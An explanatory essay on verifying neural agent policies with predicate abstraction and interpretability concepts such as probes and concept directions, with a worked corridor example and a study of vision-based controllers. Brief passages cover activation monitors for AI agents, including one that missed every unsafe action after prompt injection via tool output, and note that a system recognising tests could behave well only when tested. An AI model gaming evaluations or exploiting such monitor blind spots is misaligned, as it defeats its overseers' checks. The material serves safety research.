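# Using interpretability-derived concepts as the vocabulary for verifying agent behavior

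## Policies, predicates and concepts: the background

Verifying an agent means trying to prove that it cannot cause a stated harm. The agent may be a robot, an aircraft controller or a language model that operates software. In each case, a neural network repeatedly picks actions, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next. The number of possible situations is usually enormous, so engineers replace them with a much smaller model. They describe this model using predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a situation, such as "a person is within two metres".

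Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, has separately produced methods for finding concepts inside networks. A concept is a property that people can name and judge, such as "metallic" for an image or "making a threat" for a passage of text. If such concepts could serve as the predicates of a verification, people could understand what a proof is about and judge whether it covers the harm they had in mind. It is unsettled whether concepts can serve this purpose, and stating the question exactly requires terms from both fields.

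### Policies, states and safety properties

A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) studies tasks in which a state gives a whole number to each of a fixed list of variables, such as a car's position and speed. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. When the policy is a neural network, it takes the state's variables as inputs and computes one number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The action leads to a next state, which can depend on chance, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a run. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) also covers policies with a memory, for which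 the state has to include past observations as well as the current one.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines safety as a program never getting into a bad state. What counts as bad depends on the task. For a factory robot, it might be exceeding a speed limit near workers or entering a dangerous part of the plant. Vinzent and colleagues define safety using a start condition φ₀, which describes the states in which a run may begin, and an unsafety condition φᵤ, which describes the states that must never occur. An unsafe state is reachable if some run leads to it from a state satisfying φ₀, and a policy is safe if no unsafe state is reachable. If an action can have several outcomes, the policy is unsafe even if only one of them leads to an unsafe state. In one of their test problems, a truck must deliver packages across a bridge. The truck and the packages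 start on the near side, and a state is unsafe if the truck is on the bridge with too heavy a load.

This is a stronger requirement than checking individual decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by laser range readings and can go forward, left or right. A single-step check might establish that the robot never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly noisy. But a policy can pass such a check at every step and still end in a collision, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

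A claim about runs of any length needs an inductive proof, as Albarghouthi points out. The usual form is to find a set of states, call it I, that meets three conditions:

- every start state lies in I;
- no unsafe state lies in I;
- whenever the agent is in a state of I and takes the action its policy picks, every possible next state also lies in I.

A run that begins in I can then never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. This can be proved without examining each run, but the proof requires a description of I that is short enough to write down and check. A vocabulary of predicates supplies that description.

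### Why testing and listing every state fall short

The obvious alternative to a proof is to run the agent many times and look for failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its public release. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, the paper infers that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is somewhat generous, because if failures are independent, the record supports only an upper bound of about three per million miles at 95% confidence. Neither bound can be relied on once conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A system that can recognise a test could also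 behave well only when tested.

Another method is to list every state the policy can reach and check whether any is unsafe. This gives a definite answer if it finishes, but eight variables with a hundred values each already have 10¹⁶ combinations. Vinzent and colleagues tried it on policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, tiny networks by current standards. It verified each policy for a small car-racing task in under a second but exceeded the four-gigabyte memory limit on every other task.

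They also tried bounded model checking, in which a solver looks for an unsafe run of at most L steps and L is then increased. The method was good at finding short failures, and it found a three-step unsafe run in the racing task. But each additional step adds another copy of the network to the solver's problem. Within twelve hours, the search covered at most twelve steps in the racing task and at most seven in the others, and for some of the larger networks it did not complete even one step. When the search finds no short unsafe run, a longer one may still exist.

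Predicate abstraction makes a large state space manageable by treating all states that agree on a chosen set of predicates as one abstract state. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 abstract states, however many real states there are. An abstract model is an over-approximation if it contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly some extra ones. If such a model is safe, so is the agent.

### Where concepts come from

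The predicates in that work are inequalities, such as x ≤ y, over variables that the task already supplies. An agent that works from camera images or text has no variable for "a person is within two metres". It needs a readout, which is a function that computes a concept's strength or truth value from the raw input or from the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Interpretability researchers have several ways of building readouts.

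A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took prompts labeled as attack or harmless, recorded the activations of a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model at each token (a word or piece of a word), and trained the probe to predict the label. The simplest version scores a prompt by averaging w·x over its tokens, where x is the activation vector and w is a list of learned weights. The score is then compared with a threshold to give a yes or no. Probes add little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, and this work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They also found that probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

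Concept directions are based on the assumption that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, which is to collect activations from examples with the concept and from examples without it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The strength of the concept in a new input is how far the input's activation extends along this vector.

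Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid needing labelled examples by using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention a concept, then measure the concept's strength in an image as the cosine of the angle between that average and the image's vector. To apply this to a different image classifier, they fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the classifier's activations to CLIP's. They caution that a network may entangle its concepts, so that a given concept has no separate direction.

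Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector a from a large stock of directions:

a ≈ b + f₁(a)·d₁ + f₂(a)·d₂ + … + fₙ(a)·dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and training pushes almost all of the coefficients fᵢ(a) to zero on any one input. Each direction with its coefficient is a feature. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will correspond to something specific, which people can label after looking at the inputs that activate it, though the label can be wrong. Rozenfeld and colleagues also object that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and are not guaranteed to find the particular concept a safety policy needs.

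Finally, a designer can build the concepts into the network, so that it first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), the network learns human-readable rules for computing answers, and standard verification software can check those rules against a constraint. For example, a constraint might require that whenever the network predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon". The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the network's predictions, so it holds even if the bird in the picture has no black on its wings.

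### Three jobs for a concept

A concept can enter the verification of an agent in different places, and the evidence it needs depends on the place.

Mangal and colleagues designed a specification language for stating claims about a classifier in terms of concepts. One of its sentences requires that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears". Whether such a sentence is true depends on the classifier, the concept readouts and the scope, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. The sentence holds if it is true for every input in the scope. The scope may be all possible inputs, a region of them, or a collection of test images, so the same sentence can make a very strong claim or a modest one. Changing the readout for "wheels" also changes the claim, even if the wording stays the same.

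A concept can also group states inside a proof or an analysis. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) cluster the states from an agent's recorded runs into a graph, label the nodes with user-defined predicates, and pass the graph to a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a property. Each violation is reported as a readable path, in which the agent starts at a certain place, moves northeast and enters a risk area. Le and colleagues treat such a path as conclusive but a clean result as inconclusive, because the recorded runs may lack some transitions. With an over-approximation, a clean result proves safety, but a violation may be spurious, meaning that it is possible in the model but not in reality. A graph of clusters can miss real violations and can also report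 spurious ones, since a path may join steps that no single run could take in succession. It is therefore prudent to replay a reported violation on the real agent.

These two jobs call for a distinction between claim predicates and proof predicates. A claim predicate appears in the safety claim, so people have to understand it correctly. A proof predicate only groups states during the proof and doesn't need to mean anything to people. For example, the inequality 3x − 2y ≤ 7 can be a proof predicate if it separates the states that the proof needs to distinguish. Mazouni and colleagues criticized early work on neural policies for requiring people to supply proof predicates by hand. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) instead used failed proof attempts to guide the choice. Giving a proof predicate a misleading name doesn't affect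 the proof, because the solver uses only the formula. Misreading a claim predicate doesn't affect the proof either, but it leads readers to believe something that nobody has proved.

The remaining job is to trigger an alarm while the agent runs. The GAVEL system of Rozenfeld and colleagues trains a classifier to detect concepts in a language model's activations at each token, records the concepts that have appeared in the conversation, and applies rules to that record. One rule, meant to catch phishing messages, refuses a request if the model is creating content that directs its reader to click on something, grant something or give personal information. GAVEL doesn't need to predict what the agent could do in other circumstances, because it monitors the run in progress.

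An alarm needs a threshold, and a readout that looks accurate overall can fail at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored the activations of a language-model agent that had just read hostile instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. With the threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent then acted unsafely. The sample was two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, but that shortfall is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 38.

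### From a concept-level check to a safety claim

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to show that a self-driving cart never exceeds walking pace while a person is within two metres. The vocabulary contains the concepts "near" and "fast", each with a readout, and a checker has found that no run of an abstract model reaches a state where both are true. Up to five premises must hold for this result to establish anything about the cart.

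1. The vocabulary can state the hazard. "Near" and "fast" must between them capture the danger. If a stationary cart can injure someone by dropping its load, they do not.
2. Each readout agrees with its concept over the whole scope. The readout for "near" must be true when a person is near, including a person who is crouching or half hidden by a shelf.
3. The agent's choices depend on the concepts as the explanation states. If the explanation is that the cart brakes because it detects a person, then it must not be braking for yellow safety vests.
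4. The remainder, meaning the part of the network's computation that the explanation does not account for, cannot change the verdict.
5. The abstract model contains every transition that the real cart can make in its real surroundings.

Therefore the verdict holds of the agent.

If the model contains every real transition (premise 5), then no real run reaches a state in which both readouts are true. If the readouts also agree with their concepts (premise 2), then no real run has the cart moving fast near a person. If that description captures the hazard (premise 1), nobody gets hurt in the way the operator feared. A readout that misses people who are present invalidates the proof, while one that reports people who are absent only makes the proof harder to complete.

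The premises about the agent's reasons (3) and about the remainder (4) matter when the builder of the abstract model has derived the agent's behaviour from a concept-level explanation of the network. The model then contains every real transition only if the explanation is correct and what it omits is harmless. In the method of Vinzent and colleagues, the solver works with the entire network, neuron by neuron, so it needs no such explanation. Their predicates are arithmetic conditions on the state's own variables, so a faulty readout is unlikely as long as those variables are accurate. The method still depends on stating the hazard and modelling the environment correctly.

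Other methods rely on different assumptions. If a network computes its answer only from named concepts, with no other path from input to answer, its design determines how the answer depends on those concepts. Most of the uncertainty is then about the readouts. An alarm also depends on the readouts and on a suitable threshold, but it doesn't need a model of every possible transition.

A large language model acting as an agent is the case where concepts are most attractive, and also the one that needs all five premises. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the type of network behind these models, among the open problems of the field. A transformer's attention and softmax operations break the piecewise-linear structure that many current verification methods exploit, and its decisions depend on a history of variable length. If no solver can handle the network itself, the solver has to work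 on a concept-level explanation of it instead.

For claims about whole runs, the scope also has to include every state the agent can bring about, because the agent influences which states it encounters. Agreement between readout and concept on a fixed set of test images is therefore not enough, since some of these states may look unlike any image in the set.

### The attraction and the worry

Albarghouthi reports, and shares, a common view among verification researchers that specifying what a system should do is harder than verifying that it does it. This is plainly true for a camera-driven agent, since nobody can define "a person" as a condition on pixel values. A vocabulary of concepts lets people who know the domain write the requirements themselves, and lets others dispute them. A safety officer can object that a required distance of two metres is too short, but could not make a comparable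 objection to a formula over ten thousand activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share and audit rules written in concepts, as security teams already do with rules for intrusion-detection tools such as Snort. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to encode a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, which is hard to imagine unless the participants can read the specifications.

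The same readability also makes it easy to mistake a proof about a measurement for a proof about the world. For the cart, the checker proves that the "near" and "fast" readouts are never true together. People will report this as "the cart never moves fast near a person", but the cart could still move fast near someone the "near" readout misses. The proof can't reveal such a miss because it covers only the output of a function that somebody named "near", not the actual presence of a person.

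Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour formal guarantees, define them relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. In practice, it matters how easy the dependence is to see. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) places an image generator in front of a controller that steers by camera images. The combined network maps a few well-defined variables to a control action, and existing tools can verify it. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If glare on the lens yields an image outside that set, the proof does not constrain what the controller does. The substitution of generated images for real ones is easy to see here because the generator is a separate component that an engineer can inspect and test. The same kind of substitution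 is much harder to notice when a readout is named with an ordinary English word.

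## How predicates turn a neural policy into a model that can be checked

*Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) introduced predicate abstraction for programs with infinitely many states, such as communication protocols whose message lists can grow without limit. In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann extended it to agents whose actions come from a neural network. Their version lets us say exactly what a predicate contributes to a proof, and so what a human-readable concept would have to contribute if it replaced that predicate.

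### Grouping states

Real states that agree on every chosen predicate form one abstract state, or group. The abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if at least one real state in A has a transition into B. Likewise, a group is a start group if it contains a start state, and unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. These rules make the model an over-approximation.

Graf and Saidi built such models with PVS, a theorem prover. For each group, program step and predicate, PVS tried to prove that the predicate must be true after the step, and then that it must be false. If both attempts failed, the method kept both possibilities, since both outcomes might really occur or the prover might be too weak to rule one out. Keeping both could only add behaviour to the model, so a weak prover could make a proof harder to obtain but could not make it wrong. With ten predicates and five program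 steps, this takes up to 101 proof attempts per group.

One of their examples is the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for sending messages over an unreliable channel. They wanted to prove that the receiver always has every message sent so far, except possibly the latest. They began with two predicates taken from conditions in the program. These gave a model with five abstract states in 68 seconds, but it was too coarse to prove the property. Adding the two halves of the property as predicates did not make the model more precise. They could prove the property only after adding a predicate about the protocol's internals, that the message in the channel is the latest one sent.

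### Keeping only what the policy does

An agent can usually take many actions that its policy never selects. A cart could drive off a loading dock, but a good policy would not make it do so. A model that includes every possible action will therefore contain many accidents that the agent would never cause.

Vinzent and colleagues remove these by abstracting only the transitions that the policy takes. They describe the environment using rules, each of which has an action, a condition under which the action is possible, and a formula for the next state. Several rules can share an action, which is how the model represents uncertain outcomes. The abstract model then has a transition from group A to group B under an action if there is a real state s that meets four conditions:

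- s belongs to A;
- the action is possible in s;
- the policy picks that action in s;
- the action can take s into B.

Policy predicate abstraction adds the third condition to ordinary predicate abstraction. A search begins with the start groups, tests which groups the policy can enter next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it never reaches an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

To see why, suppose the policy had a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from a start state to an unsafe state. The group of s₀ is a start group, and the group of sₙ is unsafe. For each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, the state sᵢ meets all four conditions, so the model has a transition from the group of sᵢ to the group of sᵢ₊₁. The model would therefore contain a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If it contains no such path, the policy has no such run of any length.

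The argument requires only that each predicate be either true or false in every state. When the search succeeds, the groups it reached together form the set I needed for an inductive proof.

A policy can be safe in this sense and still be useless. Vinzent and colleagues treat a run as finished if the policy picks an action that is impossible in the current state, so an agent that gets stuck before causing harm counts as safe.

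### How a solver represents the network

The four conditions are tested with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations, inequalities and logical conditions has a solution. Graf and Saidi had to use a theorem prover because the solvers now used for this did not yet exist, as Graf recalls on the Verimag laboratory's website.

Vinzent and colleagues give the full encoding in a technical report. The solver receives one set of variables for the current state and another for the next state. The groups, the condition on the action and its effect all become arithmetic conditions on these variables. The network adds two conditions for each hidden neuron:

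z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

v = z if z ≥ 0, and v = 0 otherwise

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's and b are the network's trained weights, and v is the neuron's output. This kind of neuron is called a ReLU. A last set of inequalities requires the chosen action to score higher than every other action. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it has found a real state that justifies the transition. If it proves that no such values exist, no state in the group permits the transition, including untested states.

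The "otherwise" in each neuron can double the number of cases to check. The largest networks in the study have 128 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and a general-purpose solver on its own completed very few of the models. Vinzent and colleagues made the method practical by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, there is none with whole numbers. If the solution puts 2.5 packages on a truck, they search again, once with "at most 2" and once with "at least 3". They could also skip this second search and keep the transition, which at worst adds behaviour to the model.

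The encoding must match the network that actually runs. For example, requiring the chosen action to score strictly highest leaves out ties. An agent with two actions tied for the highest score will still take one of them, so a cautious encoding would allow both. Deployed networks also round their numbers, while the solver's arithmetic is exact, so the network and the solver could choose different actions when scores are very close.

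### A corridor with six cells

A small example shows the whole procedure. An agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0, and cell 5 is unsafe because the floor ends there. In each cell, the agent either advances by one or waits. Its policy is a network with two hidden neurons:

u = max(0, x − 3) and v = max(0, 3 − x)

The score for advancing is u + v, and the score for waiting is always ½. In cell 3 both neurons are zero, so the agent waits. In cells 0, 1, 2 and 4 the score for advancing is at least 1, so it advances. The real run is therefore 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and the agent never reaches cell 5.

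The obvious first predicate is the unsafe condition, "x = 5". The table shows the results with this predicate alone, then with the readable concept "near the edge" (x ≥ 3) added, and then with "x ≤ 3" added as well.

| Predicates | Groups of cells | Path found by the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} → {5} | false alarm |
| x = 5, x ≥ 3 | {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} | {0, 1, 2} → {3, 4} → {5} | false alarm |
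| x = 5, x ≥ 3, x ≤ 3 | {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | {0, 1, 2} → {3}, where it stays | proved safe |

With "x = 5" as the only predicate, cells 0 to 4 form one group. The policy moves the agent from cell 4 to cell 5, so the model has a transition from the start group to the unsafe group. This counterexample is spurious because the agent can never reach cell 4.

The concept "near the edge" doesn't help here because it groups cells 3 and 4, which the proof must separate. To test whether a step from that group can reach cell 5, the solver looks for an x that is 3 or 4, satisfies u + v > ½ and has x + 1 = 5. It finds x = 4, where u = 1 and v = 0.

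Once "x ≤ 3" separates the two cells, the solver must find a way to advance from cell 3 alone. No solution exists, because u + v = 0 in cell 3, which is not greater than ½. The model still has a transition from cell 4 to cell 5, but the search never reaches cell 4.

The concept "near the edge" is unnecessary here because "x = 5" and "x ≤ 3" prove safety without it. If the policy waited in cell 2 instead of cell 3, "near the edge" would be the right concept to add, since the agent would never leave the group {0, 1, 2}. The corridor and the danger are the same in both cases, so whether a concept is useful in the proof depends on where the policy changes its behaviour. People who choose concepts by thinking about the danger may not know where that is.

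### Which premises the proof needs

None of the three predicate sets could have led to a false proof. The solver tests each transition on the real network, so a badly chosen predicate can only produce a false alarm, which may stop the verification from succeeding.

This is also why the proof does not need the premises about the agent's reasons (3) or the remainder (4). Even if the network in the corridor had no internal representation of "near the edge", the predicate would still group the cells correctly.

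The corridor also shows how a model can be wrong if it is built from an explanation of the network instead. Suppose researchers watch the agent and conclude that it advances until it is near the edge and then waits. This is correct for every cell the agent visits from cell 0, but wrong for cell 4. A model based on it would show that the agent is safe even if a technician sets it down in cell 4, when it would actually advance into cell 5. A model estimated from recorded runs could have the same error, since the runs never include cell 4.

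Agreement between a readout and its concept (premise 2) matters for claim predicates. In the corridor, these are "x = 5", which defines the danger, and "x = 0", which defines the start. If the floor actually ends at cell 3, or the agent sometimes starts in cell 4, the agent falls even though the proof remains correct.

The model must always contain every real transition (premise 5). The four-condition test guarantees this for the policy, but people write the rules for the environment. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so advancing sometimes carries the agent two cells. It can then slide from cell 2 to cell 4 and advance into cell 5. If the designer adds a rule for slipping, the search will find this path, but the method can't discover that the floor is slippery.

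Vinzent and colleagues also made such a choice in their racing task, where they left out the slippery road that some versions include. On a slippery road, any action can fail, so every policy would have a possible run in which all actions fail and the car crashes, and no policy would be safe. The choice is reasonable, but it restricts the result to dry roads. Marzari and colleagues regard this as a general problem because most methods for verifying learned policies assume that the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

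### How many predicates to use

Any set of predicates is sound, so one can choose a set for its speed and chance of success. Vinzent and colleagues measured how the number of predicates affects runtime. They used predicates of the form v ≥ c, which compare one state variable with a threshold, and added more in steps until the model distinguished every value of every variable.

In Blocksworld, a task in which the agent restacks blocks and must never leave all of them on the table at once, runtime was lowest with 40% of the full set of predicates in one version of the task and 56% in another. Runtime on a sliding-tile puzzle was also lowest with an intermediate number of predicates.

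With few predicates, each group covers a large region of the network's inputs, so the solver has to consider many more ways the neurons could behave. Coarse groups also create false transitions, which lead the search to explore groups that no real run visits. Adding predicates reduces both problems, but each new predicate can double the number of groups. With an intermediate number of predicates, the groups are small enough for the solver to handle and few enough for the search to finish.

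Fixing the policy and the start condition also helps, because the agent then reaches only a small part of the state space. With larger predicate sets, this saved more time than analysing the network took, so verifying the policy's behavior was faster than running ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and covers everything the agent could do.

Verification in Blocksworld was fastest when the predicates captured everything except a running count of the cost of moves. That model was also sufficient to prove the policies safe from every start state. The researchers had added the cost predicates last because they considered them the least relevant to safety, so the result reflects good judgement about which distinctions to leave out as much as it reflects the number of predicates. If they had added the cost predicates first, verification might have been fastest with a different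 number of predicates.

It also doesn't hold for every task. In the racing task, the method proved nothing safe until it had the full set of predicates. At that point every group contained a single state, so the model was no longer an abstraction. In the truck-and-bridge task, checking with small predicate sets was extremely slow. A short list of broad concepts could therefore be slow to check as well as too coarse for a proof.

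Vinzent and colleagues have since automated the choice of predicates. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) adds bounds on the probability of failure, but its experiments still use networks as small as those used in 2022.

### Predicates defined on activations

All the predicates so far have been conditions on the state's variables. Interpretability methods produce conditions on activations, such as "the probe's score is above 0.7". If the network computes its activations from the current state alone, such a condition is still either true or false in each state, so the soundness argument applies unchanged.

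The corridor shows why such predicates could be useful. The hidden neuron u = max(0, x − 3) is positive in cells 4 and 5 and zero elsewhere. The predicate "u > 0" therefore separates cell 3 from cell 4, as "x ≤ 3" does, and together with "x = 5" it proves the agent safe. A researcher who saw when this neuron is active might label it "near the edge". The label would be wrong for cell 3, which is near the edge as defined above, but the proof would still hold. The network's decisions depend on its activations, so some activations plausibly mark the distinctions a proof needs, but in a larger network a single neuron may not mark any of them so neatly.

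The solver must receive the readout as a formula. For the current state, a probe that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold adds only one inequality, because the solver already has a variable for every neuron. To determine which group the agent enters next, however, the solver also needs the network's activations in the next state. The encoding must therefore include a second copy of the network, up to the layer that the probe reads, with the next state as its input. In the corridor, this means adding u′ = max(0, x′ − 3), where x′ is the next cell. In a large model, it could nearly double a problem that is already too big. If the readout is itself a neural network, it must also be encoded twice, once for the current state and once for the next.

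Mazouni and colleagues point out that the 2022 method already requires full access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. Probes need the same access to the network, so using activation predicates requires no further access.

### Agents that see images

An agent that steers by camera doesn't receive the state directly. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write one step of such a system as

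xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e))))

The camera s turns the state xₜ and the surrounding conditions e, such as lighting and road surface, into an image. A network h estimates quantities such as the distance from the centre of the lane, a controller g picks an action, and f gives the next state. Engineers can give the solver formulas for f, g and h, but nobody has one for s. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that proving anything about the real camera function makes no sense, because engineers don't know all the conditions that affect it or what effect those conditions have.

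The transition test must then check whether the group contains a state in which the camera could produce an image that makes the policy pick the action. If glare in cell 3 can make the picture look like cell 2, the agent may advance to cell 4, and the model has to include that step. Verification therefore needs a model of how the world produces observations, and premise 5 now covers this model too.

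*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that generates a single image for each state. Earlier image generators also took a random noise vector as input. Geng and colleagues object that the noise has no physical meaning, so verifiers have to allow a wide range of it and consider far more images than the camera would ever produce. Removing it made the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times narrower on four control tasks. However, these bounds are proved for the system with the generator in place of the camera, and they may not contain the real behaviour. Training aims for a small average difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images, and that average can be small even if the error is large in a few states.

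In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) consider a single image per state too restrictive because real images vary with conditions. Their generator takes the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, and readers can see which conditions it includes.

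Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification procedure on an emergency braking task by dividing the possible starting conditions into cells and trying to prove each cell safe or find a failure in it. On a greyscale version with an existing image generator, the procedure settled every cell, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. On a colour version with their own generator, it settled over 80%. These figures include both cells proved safe and cells where the system fails, so they don't measure how safe the system is. They state that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the observation model is faithful.

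Another option is to describe the scene directly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into objects, computes how each can move or change shape in the image, and combines the results into bounds on every pixel. This suits simple simulated scenes made up entirely of a few objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart.

Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the perception network with a readable rule that gives a range of possible estimates for each true position, so they don't need to model images. They make the ranges as wide as they can while a program checker still proves the vehicle safe, and then measure how often the real system's estimates fall within them. The match exceeded 90% in some conditions but was poor in parts of the state space. The safety proof assumes that the estimates always stay within the ranges, so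 even a 90% match leaves a substantial gap between the proof and the real system. The approach makes it possible to measure this gap and find where it is largest.

A language model that operates software observes web pages, tool outputs and messages from other people. The geometry of a scene constrains a camera image, but nothing comparable limits what a stranger may write in an email. A cautious version of the model being checked could allow any text at every step. It would contain every real transition, but any concept that depends on incoming text, such as "the user has given permission", could then change from one step to the next. A proof would therefore have to show that the agent acts safely whatever it reads.

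## Giving a named concept a truth value

A predicate can group states in a proof only if it is true or false in every state and can be written as a formula for a solver. The inequality x ≤ 3 meets both conditions, but "the picture shows wheels" meets neither until someone chooses a readout for it. Mangal and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a specification language called Con_spec. Their definitions are exact enough to show what a proof about named concepts establishes, and they tried the method on a network of realistic size.

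### Rules about concepts

Con_spec has two kinds of basic statement about an image x. The statement predict(x, truck) is true if the classifier gives "truck" a higher score than any other class. The strength predicate >(x, wheels, ears), usually shortened to "wheels > ears", is true if the readout for wheels gives a larger number on x than the readout for ears. Longer rules combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or". One example is:

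predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

As before, the rule has to be true of every image in the scope.

Comparing two concepts requires no threshold, but it shows only which one is stronger. A photo of an empty beach shows neither wheels nor ears, yet one readout will almost certainly exceed the other. Con_spec expresses the presence of wheels with the predicate hasCon(x, wheels), which is true if wheels is stronger than every other concept on the list.

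Taken literally, this definition allows an image to have at most one concept, because two concepts cannot each be stronger than the other. One of the paper's examples requires the classifier to output "truck" or "car" for any image that has the concepts metallic and wheels but not ears. If each concept were compared with all the others, no image could meet that condition, so every classifier would satisfy the rule. Mangal and colleagues avoid this in practice by comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image, which requires someone to know in advance which concepts are irrelevant.

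### Computing a concept's strength

The classifier has two parts. Its encoder turns an image x into a vector of activations w, and its head turns w into a score for each class. The readout for a concept is

strength(x) = cos(Mw + d, q)

Here q is the average vector of dozens of captions for the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and Mw + d is the affine map into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues chose M and d to minimise the average squared distance between Mw + d and CLIP's own vector for the same image.

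Applying CLIP to the image directly would have required the solver to handle CLIP's image encoder as well as the classifier. With the map, the class and all the concept strengths depend on the image only through w. Two images with the same w therefore give every basic statement, and so every rule, the same truth value. This leads to the paper's main theorem, that the classifier satisfies a rule over a set of images B exactly when the head satisfies it over the set of activation vectors that the images in B produce.

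The solver needs to represent only the head and the map, not the whole network. The study used ResNet18, a standard image network with about eleven million weights, whose head is a single linear layer with 5,130 weights.

### Turning a rule into inequalities

To check the example rule, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is an activation vector that makes the classifier output "truck" while ears is stronger than wheels. It must satisfy four sets of conditions:

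- lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 activations, which confines w to a box;
- a_truck·w + b_truck ≥ a_k·w + b_k for every other class k, where the a's and b's are the weights and constants of the head;
- z = Mw + d;
- z·q_ears / ‖q_ears‖ > z·q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖.

The cosines on both sides of the last condition also divide by the length of z, which would make the condition nonlinear, but this length is positive, so it cancels. Every condition is then linear in w, and a standard solver took at most a few seconds per rule. If the conditions have no solution, the rule holds throughout the box. If they have one, the solver can also find the largest gap between the two sides of the last condition, which measures how badly the rule fails.

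An example with two activations shows how the choice of box affects the result. Let w₁ and w₂ be the strengths of wheels and ears, ignoring the shared length. The score for "truck" is w₁ + 1 and the score for "dog" is w₂. Two photos of trucks produce the activations (1, 0) and (4, 3). The classifier gets both right, and wheels is stronger than ears in both. The smallest box around them lets w₁ range from 1 to 4 and w₂ from 0 to 3. This box contains the point (2, 2.5), where "truck" scores 3 and "dog" scores 2.5, but ears is stronger than wheels. The rule fails in this box because of such points, although it holds for both photos and perhaps no photo produces that point. The rule holds in a box around the first photo alone.

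### Results on a real classifier

The case study used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photos in ten classes such as truck, cat and frog. Its concepts were the 18 attributes that annotators had marked as present or absent in each photo. Mangal and colleagues counted a concept as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it as present in more than 70% of that class's training photos. They then paired each relevant concept with each irrelevant one, with one strength predicate for each pair. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates, and the total for all ten classes is 522.

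On test photos, the affine map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors. This figure is an average over all the dimensions of CLIP's space, so it doesn't measure how well the map preserves any particular concept.

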